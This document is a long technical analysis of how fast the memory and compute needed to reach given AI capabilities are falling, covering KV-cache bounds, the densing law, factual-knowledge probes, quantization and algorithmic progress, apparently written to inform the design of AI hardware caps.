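| 3 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.009 | 3.40 |

At 4 bits, even a perfect method of rounding patternless vectors would save only another 15% of the memory. But real keys and values have patterns, and the bound doesn't limit methods that use them, such as KIVI and speculative KV coding. The bound also concerns errors in the vectors, and a model's answers may not get worse until those errors are fairly large.

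### Why the cache grows with the text

Rounding makes each cache entry smaller, but the number of entries still grows with the text. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove that no program can avoid this growth if it has to compute attention for arbitrary keys and values. The memory it needs is at least proportional to:

> number of tokens × head dimension

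Their proof turns the cache into a message. Suppose Alice has a large table of random bits, with one row per token. Bob wants to know a single bit, but Alice doesn't know which one. A standard theorem shows that if she can send only one message, its length has to be proportional to the size of the whole table. Alice and Bob could use an attention program to send it:

1. Alice enters one token for each row. The row's bits are the token's value, and its key is nearly perpendicular to all the other keys.
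2. She sends Bob the contents of the program's memory.
3. Bob enters a query that is an enlarged copy of the key for the row he wants. That token's score is far higher than the others', so the output is almost exactly its value, and Bob reads off the bit.

With 1,000 tokens, the token Bob wants gets at least 99.9% of the attention. He can recover any bit this way, so the program's memory has to be as large as the message.

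Allowing the output to be off by a fixed percentage does not let memory shrink further. The same is true when nearly all the attention goes to one token, because the program can't identify that token until the query arrives. DeepSeek-V4 keeps every cache entry for the same reason.

The theorem leaves room for quantization, since memory can be proportional to the length of the text at 16 bits per number or at 2. A real model could also escape some of its assumptions:

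- Real keys are not arbitrary. If they form clusters, a program can store a summary of each cluster. Haris and Onak leave open whether typical inputs, as opposed to the worst ones, need less memory.
- A model can fix in advance which tokens matter. With a local window, memory only has to be proportional to the length of the window.
- Very short keys can't all be nearly perpendicular, so a program can merge some of them. This applies when the head dimension is small compared with the logarithm of the number of tokens. For a million tokens the logarithm is about 14, and a typical head dimension is 128, so this escape probably won't help.

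Storing only the text and rebuilding the cache from it saves the most memory of any way around these limits, but it takes more time. The 70-billion-parameter model with eight key-value groups caches 2.6 million bits per token, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can be stored in 17 bits.

### Copying text with a fixed amount of memory

In Mamba and models that use only linear attention, the fixed-size summary that replaces the cache is called the state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that such a model can't reliably repeat a random text that contains more bits than its state. The argument is a matter of counting. Two texts that leave the model in the same state lead to the same output, so the model copies at most one of them correctly:

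> chance of copying a random text ≤ possible states ÷ possible texts

A model can correctly copy a text with 10 more bits than its state at most one time in 1,024. A state of a thousand 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a small two-layer transformer can copy very long texts. It finds the last earlier occurrence of the most recent few tokens and outputs the token that followed them. Its cache grows with the text, but no model could do this task with much less memory.

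Real models have large states, so the proof does not rule out their copying fairly long texts. One head's linear-attention table holds 16,384 16-bit numbers, which is enough bits to store almost 17,000 tokens, and a model has many such tables. In the experiments, though, fixed-state models failed on much shorter texts.

Jelassi and colleagues first trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state models. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded that length, while the best transformer was still nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

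They also compared trained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. Each model read a list of names and phone numbers, then had to give the number for one name. When the list had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer who measured only that would have missed their weakness at retrieving entries from a long list.

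These results concern small models and an early version of Mamba, and the limit is weaker for many real tasks. Ordinary prose is easier to compress than random tokens, and Mamba's copying got much worse when the researchers shuffled the words of natural text. A model that sees the question before the text can also ignore everything irrelevant, and in a test of this kind Mamba did as well as the best transformer. Jelassi and colleagues suggest hybrid models, which developers have since built.

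### Buying memory with time

A program can often discard a result and compute it again later. Checkpointing does this during training for about a third more arithmetic.

Generating text without a KV cache takes far longer. Suppose an H200 runs the 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and is 100,000 tokens into a conversation. With the cache, which takes up 33 GB, the chip can read everything it needs for a new token in about 0.014 seconds. Without it, the chip has to process the whole text again for every token, which takes at least 14 seconds, or a thousand times as long.

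In 2025, the computer scientist Ryan Williams proved that every computation of a certain kind allows a trade of this sort. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, considers multitape Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on several tapes and move one cell at a time. If such a machine takes t steps, another can get the same answer with memory proportional to:

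> √(t × log t)

The previous best general result, from 1975, was t ÷ log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old formula gives about 25 billion cells of memory and the new one about 6 million.

Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends only on the results of a few earlier ones, so the blocks form a tree with the final answer at its root and about t ÷ b levels. Storing one result of b bits for every level would take t bits and save nothing. But in 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to evaluate such trees that reuses the same memory at every level. Leaving out constants, the total becomes:

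> memory = b + (t ÷ b) × log b

Larger blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The two balance when b is about √(t × log t), which gives Williams's result.

The method is useless in practice because it recomputes the same blocks many times. For a trillion steps, the tree has about 160,000 levels. If each block depends on two others, the number of branches can double at every level, to as many as 2^160,000. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) explains that the program also has to try different patterns of movement along the tapes, because it can't compute the right one in advance.

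*Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) presents a faster way to evaluate trees that uses slightly more memory. Its running time is polynomial only in the size of the whole tree written out, and Williams's trees are far too large for that to help.

Williams extended the theorem to programs whose pattern of reads and writes is easy to predict, but not to every computer that can jump to any memory address. Much of a language model's arithmetic has such a pattern, so this restriction may not be the main obstacle. But the theorem counts only working memory and assumes that the program can reread its input at any time, so a model's weights would still have to be stored somewhere.

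### Reasoning and facts kept elsewhere

The capacity limits apply to information without a pattern. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but a short multiplication procedure can replace all of them. Basareh and colleagues found a simple case of this in their own models, where a narrower model could memorize the same number of facts when the facts followed rules such as "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling".

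A smaller model might therefore reason as well as a larger one while knowing fewer facts. Li (2026) tests this distinction between reasoning and factual knowledge on released models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. None of the results above gives a minimum number of gigabytes for reasoning.

Facts also don't have to be stored in the weights. A model can look them up in a database or with a search engine, which often works for obscure facts it has not memorized reliably. The 14 billion bits in Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate would fit on any phone, and the sources, stored as ordinary text, would take up only a small part of a server's flash storage. Only the retrieved passages have to enter the model's cache, and the operator can delete them from the cache after the model answers.

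## Released models over time: how fast memory needs have fallen

Released models show how quickly developers have moved towards the mathematical lower limit on memory. Developers can save memory on weights by storing each one in fewer bits or by training a smaller model that does the same work. Training smaller models has saved far more memory than using fewer bits when ability is measured by benchmark scores, but very little when it is measured by knowledge of obscure facts.

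### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers get out of each parameter. They call this capability density:

> capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. Its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

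To avoid training a reference model at every size, the researchers trained small ones at six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula to their loss on the benchmark answers:

> loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Models this small mostly score close to chance on the benchmarks, so Xiao and colleagues used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. For each released model, they used this curve to convert its score to a loss, then calculated the N that a reference model would need to reach that loss after training on a trillion tokens.

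They did this for 29 open models, using five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Density rose from below 0.1 for Meta's Llama-1, released in February 2023, to about 3 for Google's Gemma-2-9B, released in June 2024. A line through the natural logarithms of the record densities rises by 0.0073 a day, so the highest density doubled every 95 days.

The summary of the paper gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, and Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives 3.5 months for data that run to April 2025. Small differences like these matter over a year:

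> 95 days: 2^(365 ÷ 95) = 14.3-fold a year
>
> 3.3 months: 2^(12 ÷ 3.3) = 12.4-fold a year
>
> 3.5 months: 2^(12 ÷ 3.5) = 10.8-fold a year

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that needs the draft treaty's full 1,280 GB would be matched a year later by one that needs 119 GB, which fits on two H100s.

This saving came from training new models, and developers mostly could not get it by shrinking models they already had. Xiao and colleagues also looked at models made by cutting parts out of a larger model or by training a small model to imitate a larger one. Of these, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the larger model it came from.

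### Why elevenfold is probably too high

Much of the rise in density came from more and better training data. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, which takes about eleven times as many operations per parameter. The reference model always gets one trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion has a higher density from the extra text alone. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, ask whether the law might simply reflect developers using ever more compute on small models. To the extent that it does, developers saved memory by using more computation, and a compute cap would have slowed those savings.

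The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the reference models. The largest of them was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion that the formula assumes. With D fixed, the formula's loss can never fall below b ÷ D^β, however many parameters the reference model has, so a model's effective size rises steeply as its loss approaches that floor. If α is 0.3, halving the distance to the floor multiplies the effective size by ten. A small error in the fit can therefore cause a large error in density.

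Benchmark tuning is another problem. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers optimize their models for well-known tests, and that some training data contain material similar to the test questions. They tried to limit these effects by excluding models that were trained further after pretraining, but they took most scores from the developers' own reports.

The trend also depends on which models are included. The line follows the models with the highest density so far, so one overrated model can raise it. MiniCPM-3-4B, which also reached a density of about 3, comes from ModelBest, a company whose researchers co-wrote the paper. When Xiao and colleagues measured density with the MMLU exam alone and included models back to GPT-3, it grew by about 0.48% a day before ChatGPT came out, or 5.8-fold a year.

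### Frontier ability on a gaming card

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI examined how far the best open models that fit on one gaming card were behind the best models of any size. An Nvidia RTX 5090 costs under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. It can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters with 4-bit weights, along with a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. For the previous card, which has 24 GB, Epoch set the limit at 28 billion parameters.

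The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, 7.3 months on the MMLU-Pro exam, 7.4 months on the GPQA Diamond science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

Converting this lag into a yearly factor for the fall in memory needs requires knowing how large the frontier models were, which their developers mostly keep secret. But Epoch's data also include many open models of known size. The table pairs a larger model with a later, smaller one that had a similar score.

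| Test | Larger model | Smaller model | Reduction in parameters | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B), January 2025: 62.0 | Hunyuan 4B, August 2025: 61.1 | 7.9-fold in 6 months | 48-fold |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024: 70 | DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B), May 2025: 74 | 4-fold in 8 months | about 7-fold |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-3 Medium 14B, April 2024: 54.0 | Hunyuan 4B, August 2025: 51.9 | 3.3-fold in 15 months | 2.6-fold |

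Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored about as well on GPQA as a model eight times its size from the same year, but slightly worse on MMLU-Pro than a 14-billion-parameter model from the year before. The gap could come from benchmark tuning, or the model could be good at reasoning but have little factual knowledge. Either way, anyone can get almost any yearly factor for the fall in memory needs by choosing which test to use and which two models to compare.

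Making and running the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model takes more memory than its size suggests. It was trained on answers from a 671-billion-parameter model, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes and had to be run first. It also reasons at length before it answers, which fills the key-value (KV) cache. Epoch estimates that 20,000 tokens need a cache of about 16 GB, compared with 7 GB for 8,000. The larger cache would lower the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

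Epoch AI more recently estimated that the best open models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. That estimate covers open models of any size, including some with a trillion parameters, so it does not update the result for gaming cards. One model in the data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash from February 2026, allows a rough check on that result. It is a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, which would take up about 19 GB at 4 bits. On Epoch's index of overall ability, it scored 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025). That suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months, though the margin of error on Qwen's score is several points either way.

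### Obscure facts at a fixed size

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li looked for the same trend in factual knowledge. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including when a little-known university or museum opened and what a particular computer scientist works on. A model that can narrow a founding year to 500 possibilities still has to store about 9 bits to get the answer right.

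Li fitted a formula to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

> accuracy = constant + 0.149 × log₁₀(parameters) + trend × months

A model with ten times as many parameters thus answers about 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly. If capability density doubled every 3.5 months for these questions too, a model of fixed size should gain:

> 0.149 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5 = about 0.013 a month

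Li gives the prediction as 0.0129, or 15 points a year. The measured trend was 0.0013 (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), which is not distinguishable from zero.

The same formula converts the trend into parameters:

> 10^(12 × 0.0013 ÷ 0.149) = 1.27-fold a year

The confidence interval runs from about 0.93-fold to 1.84-fold. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no improvement to a saving of almost half each year, but not with an elevenfold improvement.

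Total parameters also predicted the knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than the parameters active for each token, explaining 67% of the variation in accuracy compared with 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that part of this gap arises because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to show a clear trend. Their other comparisons still support Li's conclusion. A mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, holds about as much knowledge as an ordinary model with 600 billion.

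### How reasoning can shrink while facts do not

Li applied the same kind of formula to scores developers had published on other tests. The table shows how much models of a fixed size gained.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Gain per year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | scientific reasoning | 30 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning and knowledge | 25 | 10 |
| MMLU | reasoning and knowledge | 30 | 7 |
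| Li's questions | obscure facts | 93 | 1 |
| SimpleQA | facts | 10 | 0.4 |

Scores rose faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Li explains this by dividing a model's parameters among facts, skills such as reasoning, and command of language. Better training can fit skills and language into fewer parameters, but not independent facts.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters uses 60 billion for facts and 40 billion for everything else. If developers halve the 40 billion every year, the model shrinks to 80 billion parameters, then 70 billion, then 65 billion. It can't go below 60 billion unless they give up some of the facts. A developer who cares only about reasoning can give up most of them, and the model will then look very dense on a reasoning test.

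DeepSeek's two V4 models follow this pattern. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash roughly matches the much larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given more tokens to think with, but scores lower on knowledge tests.

### How well the factual result holds up

Benchmark tuning is a much smaller worry here, because few developers have reason to train a model on the careers of obscure computer scientists. The study's quality is a bigger worry. In a reply to Benjamin and Lawrence, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review. Benjamin and Lawrence found that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also showed that the estimated sizes of closed models depended heavily on how Li scored the models' wrong answers, and Li agreed that those estimates were unreliable.

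The trend stayed flat in all their checks. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed reasoning versions, changed the scoring, and left out the open models that Li had used to sort the questions by difficulty. The trend was always within 0.004 a month of zero, about a third of what the densing law predicted. Li's revised version, which drops 89 doubtful questions and no longer penalizes wrong answers, also gives a trend close to zero.

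Li's test may exaggerate how much knowledge depends on model size, because Li discarded questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. That removes ambiguous questions but favours questions on which size helps. Li also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and several recent closed models refuse to answer more often than their predecessors. If newer open models do the same, their scores may understate their knowledge and hide progress.

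A flat trend also doesn't prove that developers have reached a limit. They might store more facts per parameter if they tried, but they have little commercial reason to teach models obscure facts, such as the founding dates of minor museums.

DeepSeek's latest model is tentative evidence of this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that before fine-tuning the model has about as much world knowledge as V4-Pro, with a third of the parameters, and credits better training data for part of its efficiency. That parameter count excludes the model's Engram tables. With them, the model has 748 billion parameters, a little under half as many as V4-Pro. That is still a large saving within a few months, but the knowledge comparison relies on the developer's own tests, which probably cover better-known facts than Li's.

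### Bits per weight

The other way to save memory on weights is to use fewer bits for each one. The table lists some large open models as their developers released them. The figures marked "at least" are calculated as if every weight were in the MXFP4 format.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 16 |
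| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | at least 4.25 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | at least 4.25 |

Memory needs fell about 1.4-fold a year from OPT-175B to Kimi K3. But the rate was 2.8-fold a year from DeepSeek-V2 to gpt-oss-120b, and less than 1.1-fold a year from gpt-oss-120b to Kimi K3. Nearly all of the drop happened between 2024 and 2025.

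The saving was available even earlier, because operators have been able to round finished models to 4 bits since GPTQ appeared in 2022. If a cap's strictness depends on what operators can do rather than on the format developers publish, most of this decay happened before anyone proposed a memory cap.

### Cache bytes per token

DeepSeek's models provide the clearest record of the cache, because the company has changed its attention design several times and published the dimensions. The table uses 16 bits per number throughout, so that it shows only the effect of design. It leaves out the small fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens. (DeepSeek 67B could not handle a text of 131,072 tokens, so its last figure is hypothetical.)

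| Model | Release | Numbers per token | Bytes per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | November 2023 | 194,500 | 389,000 | 51 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 34,600 | 69,000 | 9.1 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 42,900 | 86,000 | 11.3 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 4,900 | 9,800 | 1.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 0.42 GB |

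Counting the 4-bit format in which V4.1-Flash stores its cache, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* puts the total reduction since DeepSeek 67B at 437-fold. This divides into:

> 122-fold from design × 3.6-fold from fewer bits = about 437-fold

Over 34 months, that comes to 5.4-fold a year from design and 1.6-fold from fewer bits, or 8.5-fold together.

No single year matched that average. In the 19 months between V2 and V3.2, the cache per token grew by a quarter because V3.2 also had to store keys for its indexer. In the nine months after V3.2, design changes alone cut it 27-fold, a rate of about 80-fold a year. The saving from using fewer bits per number came early, since DeepSeek was already storing V2's cache in about 6 bits per number in 2024.

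Most other developers reduced memory needs more slowly. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B came out four months after V2 and needed nearly five times as many bytes per token.

Longer answers offset part of the saving. Epoch AI earlier found that average answers were getting 5 times longer each year for reasoning models and 2.2 times longer for other models. If cache needs grew in proportion to answer length, an 8.5-fold yearly saving per token would shrink to 1.7-fold per answer for reasoning models and 3.9-fold for other models.

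### Smaller models or cheaper storage

The table sets the yearly savings side by side.

| Saving | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters for the same benchmark scores | February 2023 to April 2025 | about 11 |
| Fewer parameters for the same obscure facts | September 2023 to June 2026 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8) |
| Fewer bits per weight | May 2022 to July 2026 | 1.4, but under 1.1 since August 2025 |
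| Fewer cached numbers per token (DeepSeek) | November 2023 to September 2026 | 5.4 |
| Fewer bits per cached number (DeepSeek) | November 2023 to September 2026 | 1.6 |

Storing weights in fewer bits accounts for only a small part of the fall in the memory they need. It saved a factor of four in four years, while the densing law implies the same saving from smaller models every seven months. Multiplying the annual savings from both sources suggests that the memory needed for a given benchmark score falls about 15-fold a year, and the memory needed to recall obscure facts about 1.8-fold. Both estimates are probably too high, because small models trained on a great deal of text lose more accuracy when compressed. Reducing the number of bits further can save little more memory, so future savings will depend mainly on smaller models.

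A comparison of DeepSeek's own models suggests that memory needs have fallen more slowly than the densing law implies. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash, before fine-tuning, beat V3.2 on most benchmarks with 284 billion parameters instead of 671 billion. Measured from V3.2's release in December 2025, that is a reduction of about 8-fold a year. But V3.2 seems to be a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and measured from then the reduction is 1.9-fold a year.

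For reasoning and programming, a fall of 2-fold to 10-fold a year therefore seems more likely than a steady 11-fold. A memory cap should limit AI longest on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard tests of everyday agent work, but still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

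## Released models over time: how fast compute needs have fallen

A compute cap weakens as developers learn to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, mainly because the lowest count only better training methods, while the highest also include better data and help from larger models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

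Researchers express an improvement in training as a compute-equivalent gain:

> compute-equivalent gain = FLOP the old method needs ÷ FLOP the new method needs, for the same ability

If a model took 10^24 FLOP to train last year and a developer can now match its performance with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the gain is fourfold. The combined gain from all improvements is called algorithmic FLOP efficiency, and its yearly growth is the cap decay for a compute cap.

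Falling training prices are a poor guide to how fast compute needs have fallen. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it for $73, a 600-fold saving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly splits this saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware more fully, 5-fold from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Only the better methods and data reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

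### Estimates from leading models

In 2024, a team led by Epoch AI compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that linked each model's performance to its size, training data and date. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly 3-fold each year.

Anson Ho, who led that work, has since described its weaknesses in a newsletter for Epoch AI. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Compute and methods also improved together over those years, so it is hard to tell which made the models better. Ho cites a critic, Parker Whitfill, who argued that progress might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

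Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two effects. They first combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, then assumed that:

> capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + quality of the methods

The constant k says how much extra compute helps. To measure it, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which had the same training methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, the quality term rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

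> e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6-fold a year

Only three model families had enough data. All are versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The first two give estimates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Extra compute raised the scores of the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, and got about 9-fold.

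Epoch AI estimates a slower fall in compute needs, 2-fold to 5-fold a year, by comparing two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam.

### Catching up with an older model

The estimates so far mostly concern progress at the frontier, meaning how much better methods help developers who are building the most capable models. If a cap is meant to stop an existing ability from spreading, the catch-up rate matters more. This is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after somebody has first reached it. Catching up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output. (The densing law measures a similar kind of catch-up in parameters instead of FLOP.)

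Aaron Scher, first author on the draft treaty, estimated this rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, Scher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The weighted average across levels was a 57-fold fall per year, rounded to 60 in the title, and the median was 16-fold.

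The median is more trustworthy than the weighted average, because the reductions at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Without the 30,000-fold level, the weighted average would be only about 25-fold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the 30,000-fold level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later, apparently with far less compute. The difference in compute shows that one company was more efficient than the other, but it is weak evidence of how fast methods improve.

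One commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so matching these models with less compute was easy. When Scher repeated the analysis without either model, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

The commenter accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so much. The commenter's and Scher's predictions were still fairly similar. For the year from September 2025, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold.

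Two of Alibaba's models provide a check on the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, using about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40-fold fall in compute needs per year. The two models were about equal before fine-tuning, so the newer model's reasoning training does not explain the saving. But the newer model writes much longer answers and is more expensive to run, despite being smaller.

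Reasoning counts as a large gain in these comparisons. According to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, early reasoning models' advantage on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute.

### Taking the gains apart by experiment

Comparing released models cannot show which changes saved the compute. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and changed one component at a time, an approach called ablation. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

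The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, but a model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement. For example, two changes might both make training more stable, so adding the second would help less than using it alone.

The total was only 76-fold, even including other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. The 2024 estimate of progress over the same years was 22,000-fold.

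Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the difference to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs:

- **From LSTMs to transformers.** An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the study, gives the transformer's advantage as about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. Each tenfold increase in compute thus roughly doubles the gain.
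- **Balancing model size and data.** A rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 told developers to put too much of any extra compute into parameters and too little into training text. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow equally, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use about ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. The old rule did little harm in small runs but wasted more compute as runs grew.

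Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

> 352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) = about 3,400-fold

Their more exact total is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise for years without any new ideas. The transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage over an LSTM kept growing because developers kept training larger models. The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on the baseline. Ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2-fold, which amounts to no yearly progress.

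The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 figure assumes that the trend continues over another five orders of magnitude. The study does not explain the 6.5-fold gap to the 2024 estimate, and it does not cover reasoning or other training after pretraining.

### Progress at a fixed size

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses a public contest to measure progress without any growth in scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. In the main contest, every entry must reach the same loss on the same collection of text, with no more than about 124 million active parameters. Contestants therefore can't gain from better data or a larger model.

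The contest starts from a copy of GPT-2's design, which Gundlach treats as the state of the art in 2019. By 2026, contestants had reduced the compute needed about 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all the time they saved during the contest came from doing fewer operations. Faster software and better use of the chips made training only about 1.1 times faster.

The ablation study gives almost the same rate at 10^18 FLOP, 1.58-fold a year, but the study and the contest disagree about the years they both cover, which makes the match less impressive. From 2019 to 2023, the study implies a total gain of 2.9-fold and the contest 6.8-fold. Some of the contestants' tricks probably work only on this one small model. Gundlach also had to use AI models to estimate how many operations each entry used.

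*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the rate even lower. It attributes a gain of less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 1.3-fold a year, to better learning methods other than the transformer.

### Better data and larger teachers

Much of the progress in released models comes from their training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

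Gundlach is not convinced that the data themselves improved so much. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while later developers mostly used each text once and made better choices about how much text to use. Gundlach estimates that higher quality alone, with the amount of text held constant, reduced compute needs only 2-fold to 4-fold. Counting both better text and better use of it raises the speedrun estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

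Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can save far more compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT but took only 3% as much compute to train. That is a gain of more than 30-fold, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT. Training both models would have taken 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone.

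Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, though developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Scher included them, arguing that anyone trying to catch up will use whatever models already exist. Including them is right for measuring how fast an ability spreads, but not for measuring what a developer could do alone.

### What a small cluster gains

A developer under a compute cap can't keep increasing the size of training runs, and so misses the part of the measured progress that comes from growth. How much this matters depends on how often researchers measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers:

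1. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the next year trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain seems to be 3.3-fold.
3. If the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old ones could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25. At a fixed size, the gain is therefore 2.5-fold.

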